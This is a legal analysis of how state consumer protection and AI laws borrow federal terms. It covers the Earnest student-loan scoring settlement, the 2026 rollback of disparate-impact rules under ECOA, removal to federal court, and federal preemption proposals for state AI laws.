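Most state consumer protection acts take their central ban from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Those words cover almost any business, including one that uses AI, but they give judges little guidance. Many states therefore direct their courts to look to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces section 5, and the federal courts interpret it. According to *The Standard for Determining "Unfair Acts or Practices"*, some acts require courts to be "guided by" these interpretations, while others require courts to give them "due consideration" or "due consideration and great weight".

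These state consumer protection acts copy the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices and refer to federal bodies' interpretations of it. Congress seldom amends section 5, but the FTC has changed its view of what is unfair several times. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether the state follows later interpretations or only those made by a fixed date, even when Congress has not amended the statute.

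### Connecticut's open clause and Florida's date

Under Connecticut's unfair trade practices act, state courts "shall be guided by" FTC and federal court interpretations of section 5 of the FTC Act, "as from time to time amended". The legislature chose this wording in 1976. Before then, the act defined unfair practices partly as those that FTC rules and decisions condemned. The latest supplement to the code, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices* (2026), does not change the clause.

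Connecticut's judges have read the word "guided" loosely. The FTC once judged unfairness by the "cigarette rule", which came from its 1964 rulemaking on cigarette advertising. The agency considered whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury, and a strong enough showing on one factor could be sufficient. From 1980 the agency concentrated on injury. In 1994 Congress provided that a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

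Connecticut kept the old test. Langer and Daniels (2016), two lawyers who had defended an insurer under the state act, trace this split in a bar journal. In *Naples v. Keystone Building & Development Corp.* (2010), Justice Zarella complained that the state's supreme court had "increasingly" ignored the legislature's directive.

In *Kent Literary Club of Wesleyan University v. Wesleyan University* (2021), a jury awarded $386,000 to the owner of a fraternity building after Wesleyan stopped the fraternity from housing students there. The university argued that the jury should have applied the federal test because the FTC and the federal courts had abandoned the cigarette rule. The Supreme Court of Connecticut ordered a new trial for other reasons but kept the rule until the legislature chooses another. It noted that private people cannot sue under the federal act, so the newer test had developed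 mainly for regulators and might not suit juries. Connecticut still uses a test that the FTC gave up decades ago, even though its statute contains a clause that looks like a dynamic reference.

Florida's 1973 act originally used the same phrase as Connecticut's, giving great weight to federal readings of section 5 "as from time to time amended". The state used the act against Lee Rogers, who ran word-puzzle contests by mail, and the trial judge held that it unlawfully gave away legislative power. In *Department of Legal Affairs v. Rogers* (1976), the Supreme Court of Florida upheld the act by reading it to mean the federal standard in force when the act took effect, much as Ohio's court later did with the federal food stamp law.

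Florida's legislature now writes a cutoff date for federal interpretations into the act and updates it. The date was July 1, 2001 in the Florida Senate's *Unlawful acts and practices* (2004). The Florida Senate's *Unlawful acts and practices* (2025) contains the current wording, which gives "due consideration and great weight" to federal interpretations "as of July 1, 2017". The definition of a violation, which the law firm Syfert reproduces, uses the same date for FTC rules.

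The two clauses now point to different federal law on discrimination. In October 2022 a majority of FTC commissioners first treated discrimination as an unfair practice under section 5, in a settlement with a group of car dealers. In August 2026 the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* reversed that position, concluding that section 5 allows no discrimination claims. Both positions came after Florida's date, so a Florida judge need not give either one special weight. A Connecticut judge should consider the 2026 position, but after the Wesleyan case probably need not adopt it.

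### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts's consumer protection act, chapter 93A, has nearly the same guidance clause as Connecticut's. Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell used the act against Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans, over its scoring models. On July 10, 2025, she announced that the company would pay $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

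The agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denies. The company's models scored each applicant to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Until September 2017 the refinancing model included the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. Two graduates with the same income and credit history could therefore get different scores because of how other students from their colleges had repaid. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

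Until June 2023 Earnest also refused anyone without at least a green card before assessing whether they could repay. Some refusal letters gave wrong reasons, because employees had to choose from a drop-down menu that often lacked the correct reason. Another model wrote reasons automatically, and when it produced none, the file went to an employee who could not see why the application had failed.

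Several of these allegations rest on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and national origin and requires them to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, now written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), fills in the details. The agreement alleges that each use of the default rate violated ECOA "and thereby violated" chapter 93A, and the attorney general did not bring a separate federal claim. An ECOA violation is easy to link to chapter 93A because a long-standing regulation of the attorney general's office treats a breach of the federal Consumer Credit Protection Act, which includes ECOA, as a breach of chapter 93A.

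The next paragraph of the agreement alleges, without mentioning ECOA, that the same conduct was unfair and deceptive under chapter 93A. This gave the state a second legal basis for its claim if the federal one failed.

Earnest agreed to:

- stop using the cohort default rate, a college's rank or the green card rule
- test its models for fair lending problems every year, and keep an inventory of them with the data behind each
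- appoint an internal team to oversee its algorithms, and let employees report bias to it without reprisal
- use interpretable models for lending decisions, and check that every refusal letter gives accurate reasons
- review its compliance within 180 days, correct any faults, report to the attorney general, and then report yearly for three years

The agreement defines an AI model partly in the words of 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), without citing it, but begins with a broader phrase, "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses for automated lending decisions. That phrase determines the definition's scope. The breadth was necessary because the refinancing model at the centre of the case was at first a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. Michigan's version of the federal definition might well have excluded that scorecard. Chapter 93A required no definition of AI, since it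 applies to unfair conduct whatever tool a company uses.

### When the federal regulators change their minds

The default rate allegation relied on disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms one group more than another without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Regulation B had recognised this theory since 1977 as the "effects test", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026).

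President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as they could. In August 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many state banks, removed disparate impact from its examination manual, according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, removing the effects test and stating that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact. The final rule, CFPB (2026), appeared on April 22, 2026, and took effect on July 21. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same reading of the act in June. The FTC adopted that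 reading in August but will still bring ECOA cases over intentional discrimination.

Two civil rights and community development groups sued in Massachusetts federal court on October 29, 2026, to overturn the CFPB rule, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement for one of their legal teams, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit. Neither suit seems to have produced a ruling by early December.

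An attorney general who found another lender doing what Earnest allegedly did would have an uneven case today.

| Allegation | Federal law in the Earnest agreement | Effect of the 2026 rule on a similar new case |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants | ECOA | ECOA route in doubt, state unfairness route remains |
| Automatic refusal without a green card | ECOA and Regulation B | In doubt if the claim rests on effects alone |
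| Wrong or vague reasons for refusal | ECOA and Regulation B | None |
| Underwriters overrode scores without written rules | None | None |
| No testing of models for disparate impact | None directly | State route remains, with less federal support |

For the first allegation, the new rule does not settle what ECOA means, for reasons the Supreme Court gave in 2024, but it does give the lender a second defence. ECOA protects a creditor that follows the bureau's official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that used the default rate in August 2026 could claim that protection. The protection limits liability under ECOA, but it is an open question whether it also blocks a state claim that treats an ECOA violation as an unfair practice.

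The state's safer course is to plead unfairness alone. Massachusetts courts still use a version of the cigarette rule, under which a practice can be unfair if it comes close to an established concept of unfairness, and half a century of federal lending rules is decent evidence of such a concept. The lender would reply that under the state act judges are to be guided by the FTC, which now thinks section 5 does not cover discrimination. I find the state's argument stronger because the FTC says its statement is not binding and "does not preempt federal, state, or local laws".

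The Earnest agreement also contains an undated reference. It requires company policies that ensure compliance with Regulation B but doesn't specify which version. Since July, Earnest has been able to argue that this duty no longer includes looking for disparate impact under federal law. The ban on using the default rate still applies, because the agreement names that variable.

### Who has the last word

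A state's highest court decides what the state's statutes mean, and federal judges must accept its reading. Connecticut can therefore keep a test for unfairness that the FTC has abandoned. But when a state claim depends on whether a company violated ECOA, the state judge must decide a question of federal law, and a federal agency has usually offered an answer.

Until 2024, federal courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves, giving the agency's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The decision is based on a federal statute about reviewing federal agencies, so it does not govern how state courts read state laws. Still, a state judge interpreting ECOA would have little reason to defer to the CFPB when a federal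 judge would not.

Both sides in the ECOA dispute can cite *Loper Bright*. The Court valued agency readings that were issued around the time of the statute and have stayed consistent, which describes the effects test far better than the 2026 rule. But the Court also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, and ECOA authorises the bureau to write rules that carry out the act's purposes, including exceptions.

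The bureau's best argument is the text of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying partly on that act's words about the effects of a practice, and ECOA's ban has no equivalent phrase. Supporters of the old rule point to ECOA's legislative history and note that Congress amended the law over decades without rejecting the effects test. The FTC concedes that some courts have endorsed disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the law allows them. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's view. The Fair Housing Act ruling still covers home loans, whatever happens to Regulation B.

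A state legislature can also require a kind of deference that federal courts have dropped. Florida judges must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations as they stood in 2017, although federal judges no longer have to. In 2018, Florida voters amended the state constitution to stop state judges from deferring to an agency's interpretation of a state statute. The amendment probably does not affect this requirement, because the FTC was interpreting a federal statute.

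No federal agency has a comparable record of interpreting the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which is part of a statute that organises research and places no duties on private companies. If a state AI law cites that definition, the state's judges will mostly have to rely on its wording.

The US Supreme Court can correct a state court only on a question of federal law. In *Michigan v. Long* (1983), Michigan's supreme court had excluded marijuana that police found in David Long's car, mentioning the state constitution twice but otherwise relying on federal cases. The US Supreme Court held that it could review the decision. If a state ruling appears to rest mainly on federal law, or to interweave it with state law, the Court presumes that the ruling rests on federal law unless the opinion plainly states otherwise.

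Suppose a state's highest court rules that an employer's spreadsheet is AI under a state law citing 9401(3), and explains that Congress meant the first sentence of that paragraph to stand alone. The employer could ask the US Supreme Court to review that reading of the federal text. If the state court had instead written that it was interpreting the state legislature's use of those words and consulting federal law only for guidance, the Supreme Court very likely could not review its reading.

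The US Supreme Court has reviewed a state court's reading of a borrowed term. California once exempted fuel sold to the US government from a state tax, and its supreme court held that army post exchanges were not part of the government. In *Standard Oil Co. of California v. Johnson* (1942), the US Supreme Court held that they were and left California's court to apply its own tax law. Such review is rare because the Court now hears arguments in only about sixty cases a year, so two states could read the same federal definition of AI differently for decades.

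### Moving a case to federal court

A defendant would often prefer federal court, and can move a case there from state court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. The usual ground is that the claim arises under federal law. A claim under a state act normally does not, even if the company intends to argue that federal law displaces the act, because jurisdiction depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. The Supreme Court has addressed state claims that contain a federal term in three main cases.

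In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Thompson* (1986), families sued in Ohio state court over birth defects they blamed on a morning sickness drug. They claimed, among other things, that the company was negligent because the drug's label violated federal law. The Supreme Court voted five to four to send the case back to state court. Congress had given private people no right to sue under the federal drug act, and the majority thought it would make little sense to let the same complaint into federal court as part of a state claim.

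*Grable & Sons Metal Products v. Darue Engineering* (2005) showed that a state claim could still qualify for federal court without a federal right to sue. The Internal Revenue Service had seized Grable's land over unpaid tax and sold it to Darue. Grable sued to get the land back, arguing that the agency had sent notice by certified mail when the tax code required delivery in person. The Supreme Court unanimously kept the case in federal court because it depended on the meaning of the federal statute, and the answer affected the government's ability to sell seized property.

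The Court stated the requirements in their present form in *Gunn v. Minton* (2013). Vernon Minton had lost a patent lawsuit and sued his lawyers in Texas for raising an argument too late. Whether that argument would have won was a question of patent law, but the answer mattered only to Minton and the lawyers. The justices again ruled unanimously, this time that the case belonged in state court.

A state claim now qualifies only if it meets all four conditions in the table. The last column applies them to a case in which a state attorney general sues an employer under a law that defines AI by citing 9401(3), because the employer did not disclose that a spreadsheet ranks job applicants.

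| Condition | *Grable* | *Gunn* | The spreadsheet suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim cannot succeed without deciding a federal issue | Met | Met | Met, probably |
| The parties really dispute that issue | Met | Met | Met |
| The issue matters to the federal system as a whole | Met | Not met | Probably not met |
| A federal court can take the case without upsetting the division of work between federal and state courts | Met | Not met | Probably not met |

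The first condition depends on how the legislature drafted its definition. If the state had copied the federal words, the judge would be interpreting a state definition and the suit would fail the test. The second condition would not be met in a suit over a chatbot, since nobody would seriously dispute that a chatbot is AI.

On the third condition, the employer could argue that the meaning of 9401(3) is a pure question of law that will recur in every state citing it. That is a fair argument, and stronger than any Minton had. But a ruling about a spreadsheet would not interfere with any federal agency's work, whereas a ruling for Grable might have. Congress also attached no right to sue to the definition, which is part of a research act. If citing a federal definition were enough for federal jurisdiction, federal courts would take on routine enforcement of state AI laws, which the fourth condition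 is meant to prevent. The suit would almost certainly stay in state court.

A claim based on ECOA comes closer to supporting federal jurisdiction, because Congress did let private people sue under that act. Massachusetts would still have a good argument for staying in state court if it pleaded both an ECOA-based theory and a purely state one, as it did against Earnest, because a claim that can succeed on the state theory alone does not depend on the federal issue. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that a case removed to federal court returns to state court if the plaintiff deletes the federal claims.

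Companies can also reach federal court when a private plaintiff from a different state sues for more than $75,000. They cannot use this route against an attorney general suing on the state's behalf, because a state does not count as a citizen for this purpose. Whichever route a company uses, the federal judge would have to follow the state supreme court's reading of the state act.

### Enforcers, remedies and what anyone has measured

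Only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, and it has two members, both Republicans (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Once a state copies section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, its attorney general can enforce it too, and in most states so can consumers. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* (Frost Brown Todd, 2025) describes the Earnest case as part of a run of state actions after federal enforcement shrank. The state borrowed federal wording but did not depend on federal staff or priorities to enforce it.

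State and federal remedies also differ. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC's main power to seek court orders does not let it recover money for consumers. Under chapter 93A, consumers can sue and receive double or triple damages for a wilful violation. ECOA caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual. In the Wesleyan case, the trial judge awarded $398,129 in attorney's fees, slightly more than the damages, before the appeal undid the result. A wrong guess about the meaning of a borrowed term can therefore cost a company more under the state act than under the federal one. State AI laws need not provide such remedies, and the Texas act does not.

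Having more enforcers also leads to more interpretations of the same term, but courts rule on few of them when cases settle. The FTC filed four complaints between 2022 and 2024 that treated discrimination as an unfair practice, and no court ruled on that theory in any of the cases. Earnest settled too, so no judge has decided whether its use of the default rate broke either law. The agreement gives neither the number of applicants affected nor the size of the racial gap.

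*Are State Consumer Protection Acts Really Little-FTC Acts?* (Butler and Wright, 2011) seems to be the best measurement of how far state acts depart from their federal model. A panel of consumer protection experts judged a sample of claims under state acts as the FTC would. The experts thought many of the claims concerned conduct that was lawful under FTC standards, and they expected the agency not to act against most of the conduct they thought unlawful. The result depends on the panel's judgment, and the sample is too old to include AI lending models, but the study suggests that copying the FTC's words has not made state enforcement resemble the FTC's.

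Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of credit claims that rest on ECOA through a state act, or counted how often state and federal courts disagree about the same borrowed term. There also seem to be no reported decisions interpreting the federal definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) as part of a state law, which is unsurprising because so few states have cited it.

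## Whether borrowed definitions protect state AI laws from preemption

Borrowing the federal definition of AI may not protect a state law from preemption, because Congress can displace the whole law under the Supremacy Clause, however carefully the state drafts its definitions. The Supreme Court has accepted a version of the argument that a state law can survive by matching federal law, but it did so for matching duties, and the federal definition of AI imposes no duty on anyone. Some proposals in Congress have used that same definition to identify which state laws would be preempted.

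### Federal attempts since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Negotiators offered a five-year version, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trump signed the rest of the bill as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the same law that disrupted state income taxes.

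The president then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation. A January 2026 Justice Department memo set up the task force and listed the grounds for suing, including that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order also gave the Commerce Department until March 11 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and the FTC until the same date to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that make companies alter the truthful outputs of AI models.

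The order displaced no state law by itself. An agency can displace state law through a binding regulation if Congress has given it the power, but a policy statement like the one the order requested from the FTC is not binding. In late November the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents but overstates the limits on agencies.

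On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's 2024 act, the only state AI law that the December order had singled out (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Among other things, the department challenged the act's exemption for systems that increase diversity or redress past discrimination, arguing that it authorized unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). No choice of definition would have helped Colorado against that argument. The state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*), and Governor Polis signed the replacement law three weeks after the department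 joined.

xAI sued Minnesota in July over its ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to images, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. That claim rests on the First Amendment. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue, and did not assess whether the claim would succeed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) lists an appeal. Neither case has produced a ruling on whether federal law displaces a state AI law.

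On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office named California's training-data disclosure law among those the draft would displace, and said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

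On July 23 the same sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the safety rules for large developers. Its preemption section covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no expiry date. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

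### How federal law displaces state law

Lawyers distinguish three forms of preemption:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes a clause saying which state laws it displaces.
- **Field preemption:** Congress regulates a subject so completely that courts infer it left no room for the states.
- **Conflict preemption:** a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

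The moratorium and the 2026 proposals are attempts at express preemption. Since none has passed, a challenger today would have to show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or regulates a field Congress already occupies. That is possible in particular industries. For example, the Fair Credit Reporting Act displaces some state rules on credit reports, whether or not a company uses AI to prepare them. But the statute that contains 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) organizes research, and a state rule on hiring software does not conflict with it.

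### The argument from matching duties

The argument that matching federal law protects a state law from preemption comes mainly from medical device law. Lora Lohr of Florida needed emergency surgery in 1990 after her Medtronic pacemaker failed. Federal law barred states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and Medtronic argued that this blocked Lohr's lawsuit. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about much of the case, but all nine accepted that Lohr could sue over duties that matched federal requirements. Florida's damages remedy, which federal law did not offer, did not make those duties different from the federal ones.

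*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) applied the same clause to a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's design in detail and forbidden the company to change it without permission, whereas it had cleared Lohr's pacemaker as similar to an older product. The patient's claims under New York law would have required a safer catheter than the one the FDA approved, so the Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. It repeated that a state may still provide damages when a company breaks the federal requirements.

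The matching state duty must also exist independently of federal law. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients sued a consultant for lying to the FDA to get bone screws onto the market. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because it depended entirely on the federal approval process, which the FDA polices itself. Florida's duty to make a safe pacemaker, by contrast, was older than the federal rules. A state law that only punished violations of a federal AI statute would look more like the claim in *Buckman*.

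In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), which did not involve a matching clause, Kansas had convicted three men of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took restaurant jobs. The men argued that Congress had reserved the policing of fraud by unauthorized workers for federal authorities, but the Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. The majority found that overlap between state and federal crimes did not come close to proving a conflict, and added that federal officers' enforcement preferences do not displace state law. That reasoning also counts against treating the December 2025 order as a source of preemption.

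Matching federal law did not save an Arizona provision from preemption in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). The provision made it a state crime to violate two federal requirements that foreign nationals register and carry proof of registration. Arizona had in effect borrowed the whole federal duty by cross-reference, and it argued that its law had the same aims and standards as the federal one. Six of the eight justices who took part found the provision preempted because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration. The Court's opinion also noted that Arizona ruled out probation, which federal law allowed, and that state prosecutors could bring charges even when federal officials thought prosecution unwise.

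Arizona's defeat probably has little bearing on AI laws for now. Immigration touches on foreign relations, where courts are unusually protective of federal power, and Congress had regulated registration in detail since 1940. It has passed nothing comparable for AI. Even the FRONTIER Act lists state powers it would preserve, such as consumer protection and civil rights law, which is strong evidence against any intention to occupy the whole field.

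### What a state AI law would have to match

All of these cases involved a federal duty that could be compared with the state's. A state that requires employers to tell applicants about AI screening can define AI exactly as Congress does, but no general federal law requires such a notice, so a court would have only a federal definition to compare with the state's duty. This does not currently harm the state, because without a federal duty its law has little to conflict with.

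The wording of a future preemption clause would determine how much protection a state law gains by matching federal law. The June draft required developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, California's SB 53 has the same deadlines, while New York's and Illinois's laws allow 72 hours.

If Congress enacted that reporting duty with the clause from the medical device law, California's rule would have a good chance of surviving, because its deadlines are neither different from nor additional to the federal ones. New York's would probably fail, because its 72-hour deadline is shorter. The June draft would instead have displaced every state law that specifically regulated model development, including both of these rules, and California's exact match would not have saved it. California's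 designation clause, which allows a federal reporting rule to satisfy the state's, would then have had no state duty to apply to.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is harder to apply. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. "New" could mean additional to the federal duties, in which case a state law that matched them would survive. It could also mean adopted after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive whether or not it matched. But the bill also forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, and a ban on enforcement makes most sense if it covers existing laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the goal as a uniform national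 standard in place of a patchwork, which also fits badly with leaving existing state laws in force.

The bill's preemption section is also broader than its duties. The duties concern models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California and New York use, but the preemption section protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an "artificial intelligence model" of any size. The bill would therefore bar a state from requiring incident reports from the developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even though that developer would have no equivalent federal duty. The Commerce Department could widen the gap, because the bill lets it raise the threshold but not lower it.

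A shared definition would help a state under a preemption clause like the one in *Lohr*, which allows state duties that match federal ones. If Congress required companies to disclose their use of AI and a state copied the requirement but defined AI to include hand-written formulas, the state duty would match the federal one for chatbots. For formulas it would be an additional requirement, which a company could argue was preempted. Using the federal definition would remove that mismatch, and a dynamic reference would prevent a new one when Congress amended the definition. The state would benefit only after Congress had enacted a duty with this kind of preemption clause.

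State attorneys general might still have an enforcement role even if their states' AI laws were preempted. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who opts in could sue the largest developers for breaking the bill's rules on outside assessments, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The attorney general would normally have to notify the Justice Department first, and could not sue over a violation while a federal suit over it was pending.

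### When the preemption clause uses the same definition

Borrowing a federal definition could also make a state law easier to preempt. If Congress preempted state laws regulating "artificial intelligence" as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a state that had copied that definition could hardly deny that its law regulated AI. A state with another definition could at least argue that its law covers something else.

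The House moratorium took its definition of AI from that section by cross-reference. It also covered "automated decision systems", meaning computational processes based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produce a simplified output, such as a score, to influence or replace a human decision. The June 2026 draft defined AI as a system, but its preemption clause depended on a narrower term, "artificial intelligence model". According to *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an Out of Control newsletter post defending the draft, that term meant "the set of parameter values or weights" of a function learned from training data.

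The FRONTIER Act uses the cross-reference again, and its drafters make errors with definitions, as state drafters do. The bill gives both "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the meanings they have in section 9401, but that section defines only "artificial intelligence". A judge would probably read "artificial intelligence model" as a model that fits that definition. The bill also refers to its own definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l)", although it numbers them from 1 to 22.

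The wording would have mattered because state laws use different definitions. Michigan's law requiring disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI copies the federal definition. Colorado's 2026 law on decisions such as hiring and lending uses its own term, "automated decision-making technology". California's SB 53 follows the OECD's wording.

| State law | House moratorium, 2025 | June draft, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, 2026 |
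|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, federal wording | Very probably displaced | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado, its own wording | Very probably displaced | Mostly survives, with a dispute over developers | Probably survives |
| California SB 53, OECD wording | Displaced | Displaced | Probably displaced, depending on "new" |

The moratorium would have applied most directly to Michigan's law, because the two texts share a definition of AI. Michigan could have replied that it regulates advertisers and not AI systems, but requiring a disclaimer only on AI-made advertisements is a fairly clear restriction on using AI. Some products covered by Colorado's law would have fallen outside the moratorium's definition of AI but within its definition of automated decision systems, which closely resembles Colorado's own term.

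Colorado's independent wording would have helped only if Congress had relied on the federal AI definition alone. Suppose a lender's program adds up points using weights that its staff chose by hand. Colorado's law covers the program, but on the narrower reading of the federal definition it is not AI. Colorado could then keep enforcing its law against this lender but not against a competitor whose model learned from past loans, even though software of that kind prompted the law.

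Under both 2026 proposals, whether a state law is preempted depends mostly on what it requires and of whom. Michigan's law concerns the use of AI after release, which the June draft expressly left to the states. California's SB 53 regulates how companies develop and test frontier models, so its OECD wording would not protect it from preemption. Counsel Stack reproduces that definition, which describes an AI model as a "machine-based system" rather than a set of weights. This difference would not protect SB 53 either, because the companies it covers also train weights.

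The hardest cases under the June draft are laws that put duties on both developers and users. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's 2026 law, and that courts might extend it to any law companies could obey only by changing how they train a model. Out of Control responds that Bullock overlooked the word "model". Most companies covered by Colorado's law build products on someone else's model, so they are not developing a model as the draft uses the term. The post also notes that the Texas attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over an AI system that nobody has deployed.

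That reading fits the text better. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) raises a practical objection to dividing development from deployment. Developers control the training data, the fine-tuning and the safety techniques, so if a state may regulate only deployment, the companies it can reach may be unable to fix a fault. A chatbot operator can add warnings and filters without changing the model, but an employer whose screening software learned a bias in training may be able only to stop using it. The FRONTIER Act would probably raise this problem less often because it would preempt only catastrophic-risk rules.

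### Differing definitions and interstate commerce

The Justice Department's task force can also sue without relying on any federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has not acted. The December order cited "50 different regulatory regimes" as a problem. Under this constitutional theory, a company that must test one program against dozens of definitions of AI bears a burden that no single state has considered.

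The strongest precedent for the argument is *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck that was legal in one state was illegal in the other, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. Differing definitions of AI seldom create such a conflict. If Michigan excludes a spreadsheet and Utah includes it, a company can follow Utah's rule for the spreadsheet and break no law in Michigan. It can also apply the broadest definition everywhere and give more notices than some states require. This costs money but is possible unless one state requires what another forbids.

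*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the cost argument difficult. California banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. The state imports nearly all its pork, so the burden fell mostly on farmers elsewhere, and the producers estimated that compliance would raise their production costs by about 9%. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that mainly affect business outside the state, and it let the ban stand by five votes to four. Paying a lawyer to compare definitions costs much less than rebuilding barns, and state AI laws generally apply to local and out-of-state companies alike.

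The decision still leaves some room for a challenge. Six justices said that courts may weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits even if the law does not discriminate, and four of them would have sent the case back for that weighing. An AI company could try to prove that one state's rules unavoidably change what it offers everywhere, for example because it trains a single model for the whole country. A shared definition would help the state here by removing one source of the burden. But most of the compliance work comes from differences in duties, such as New York's and California's different reporting deadlines, and the company could still object to those.

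The majority in the pork case also observed that Congress could replace California's rule with a national one, and that certain producers had so far failed to persuade it to do so. AI companies that want a single national rule are in much the same position while H.R. 9925 is in committee.
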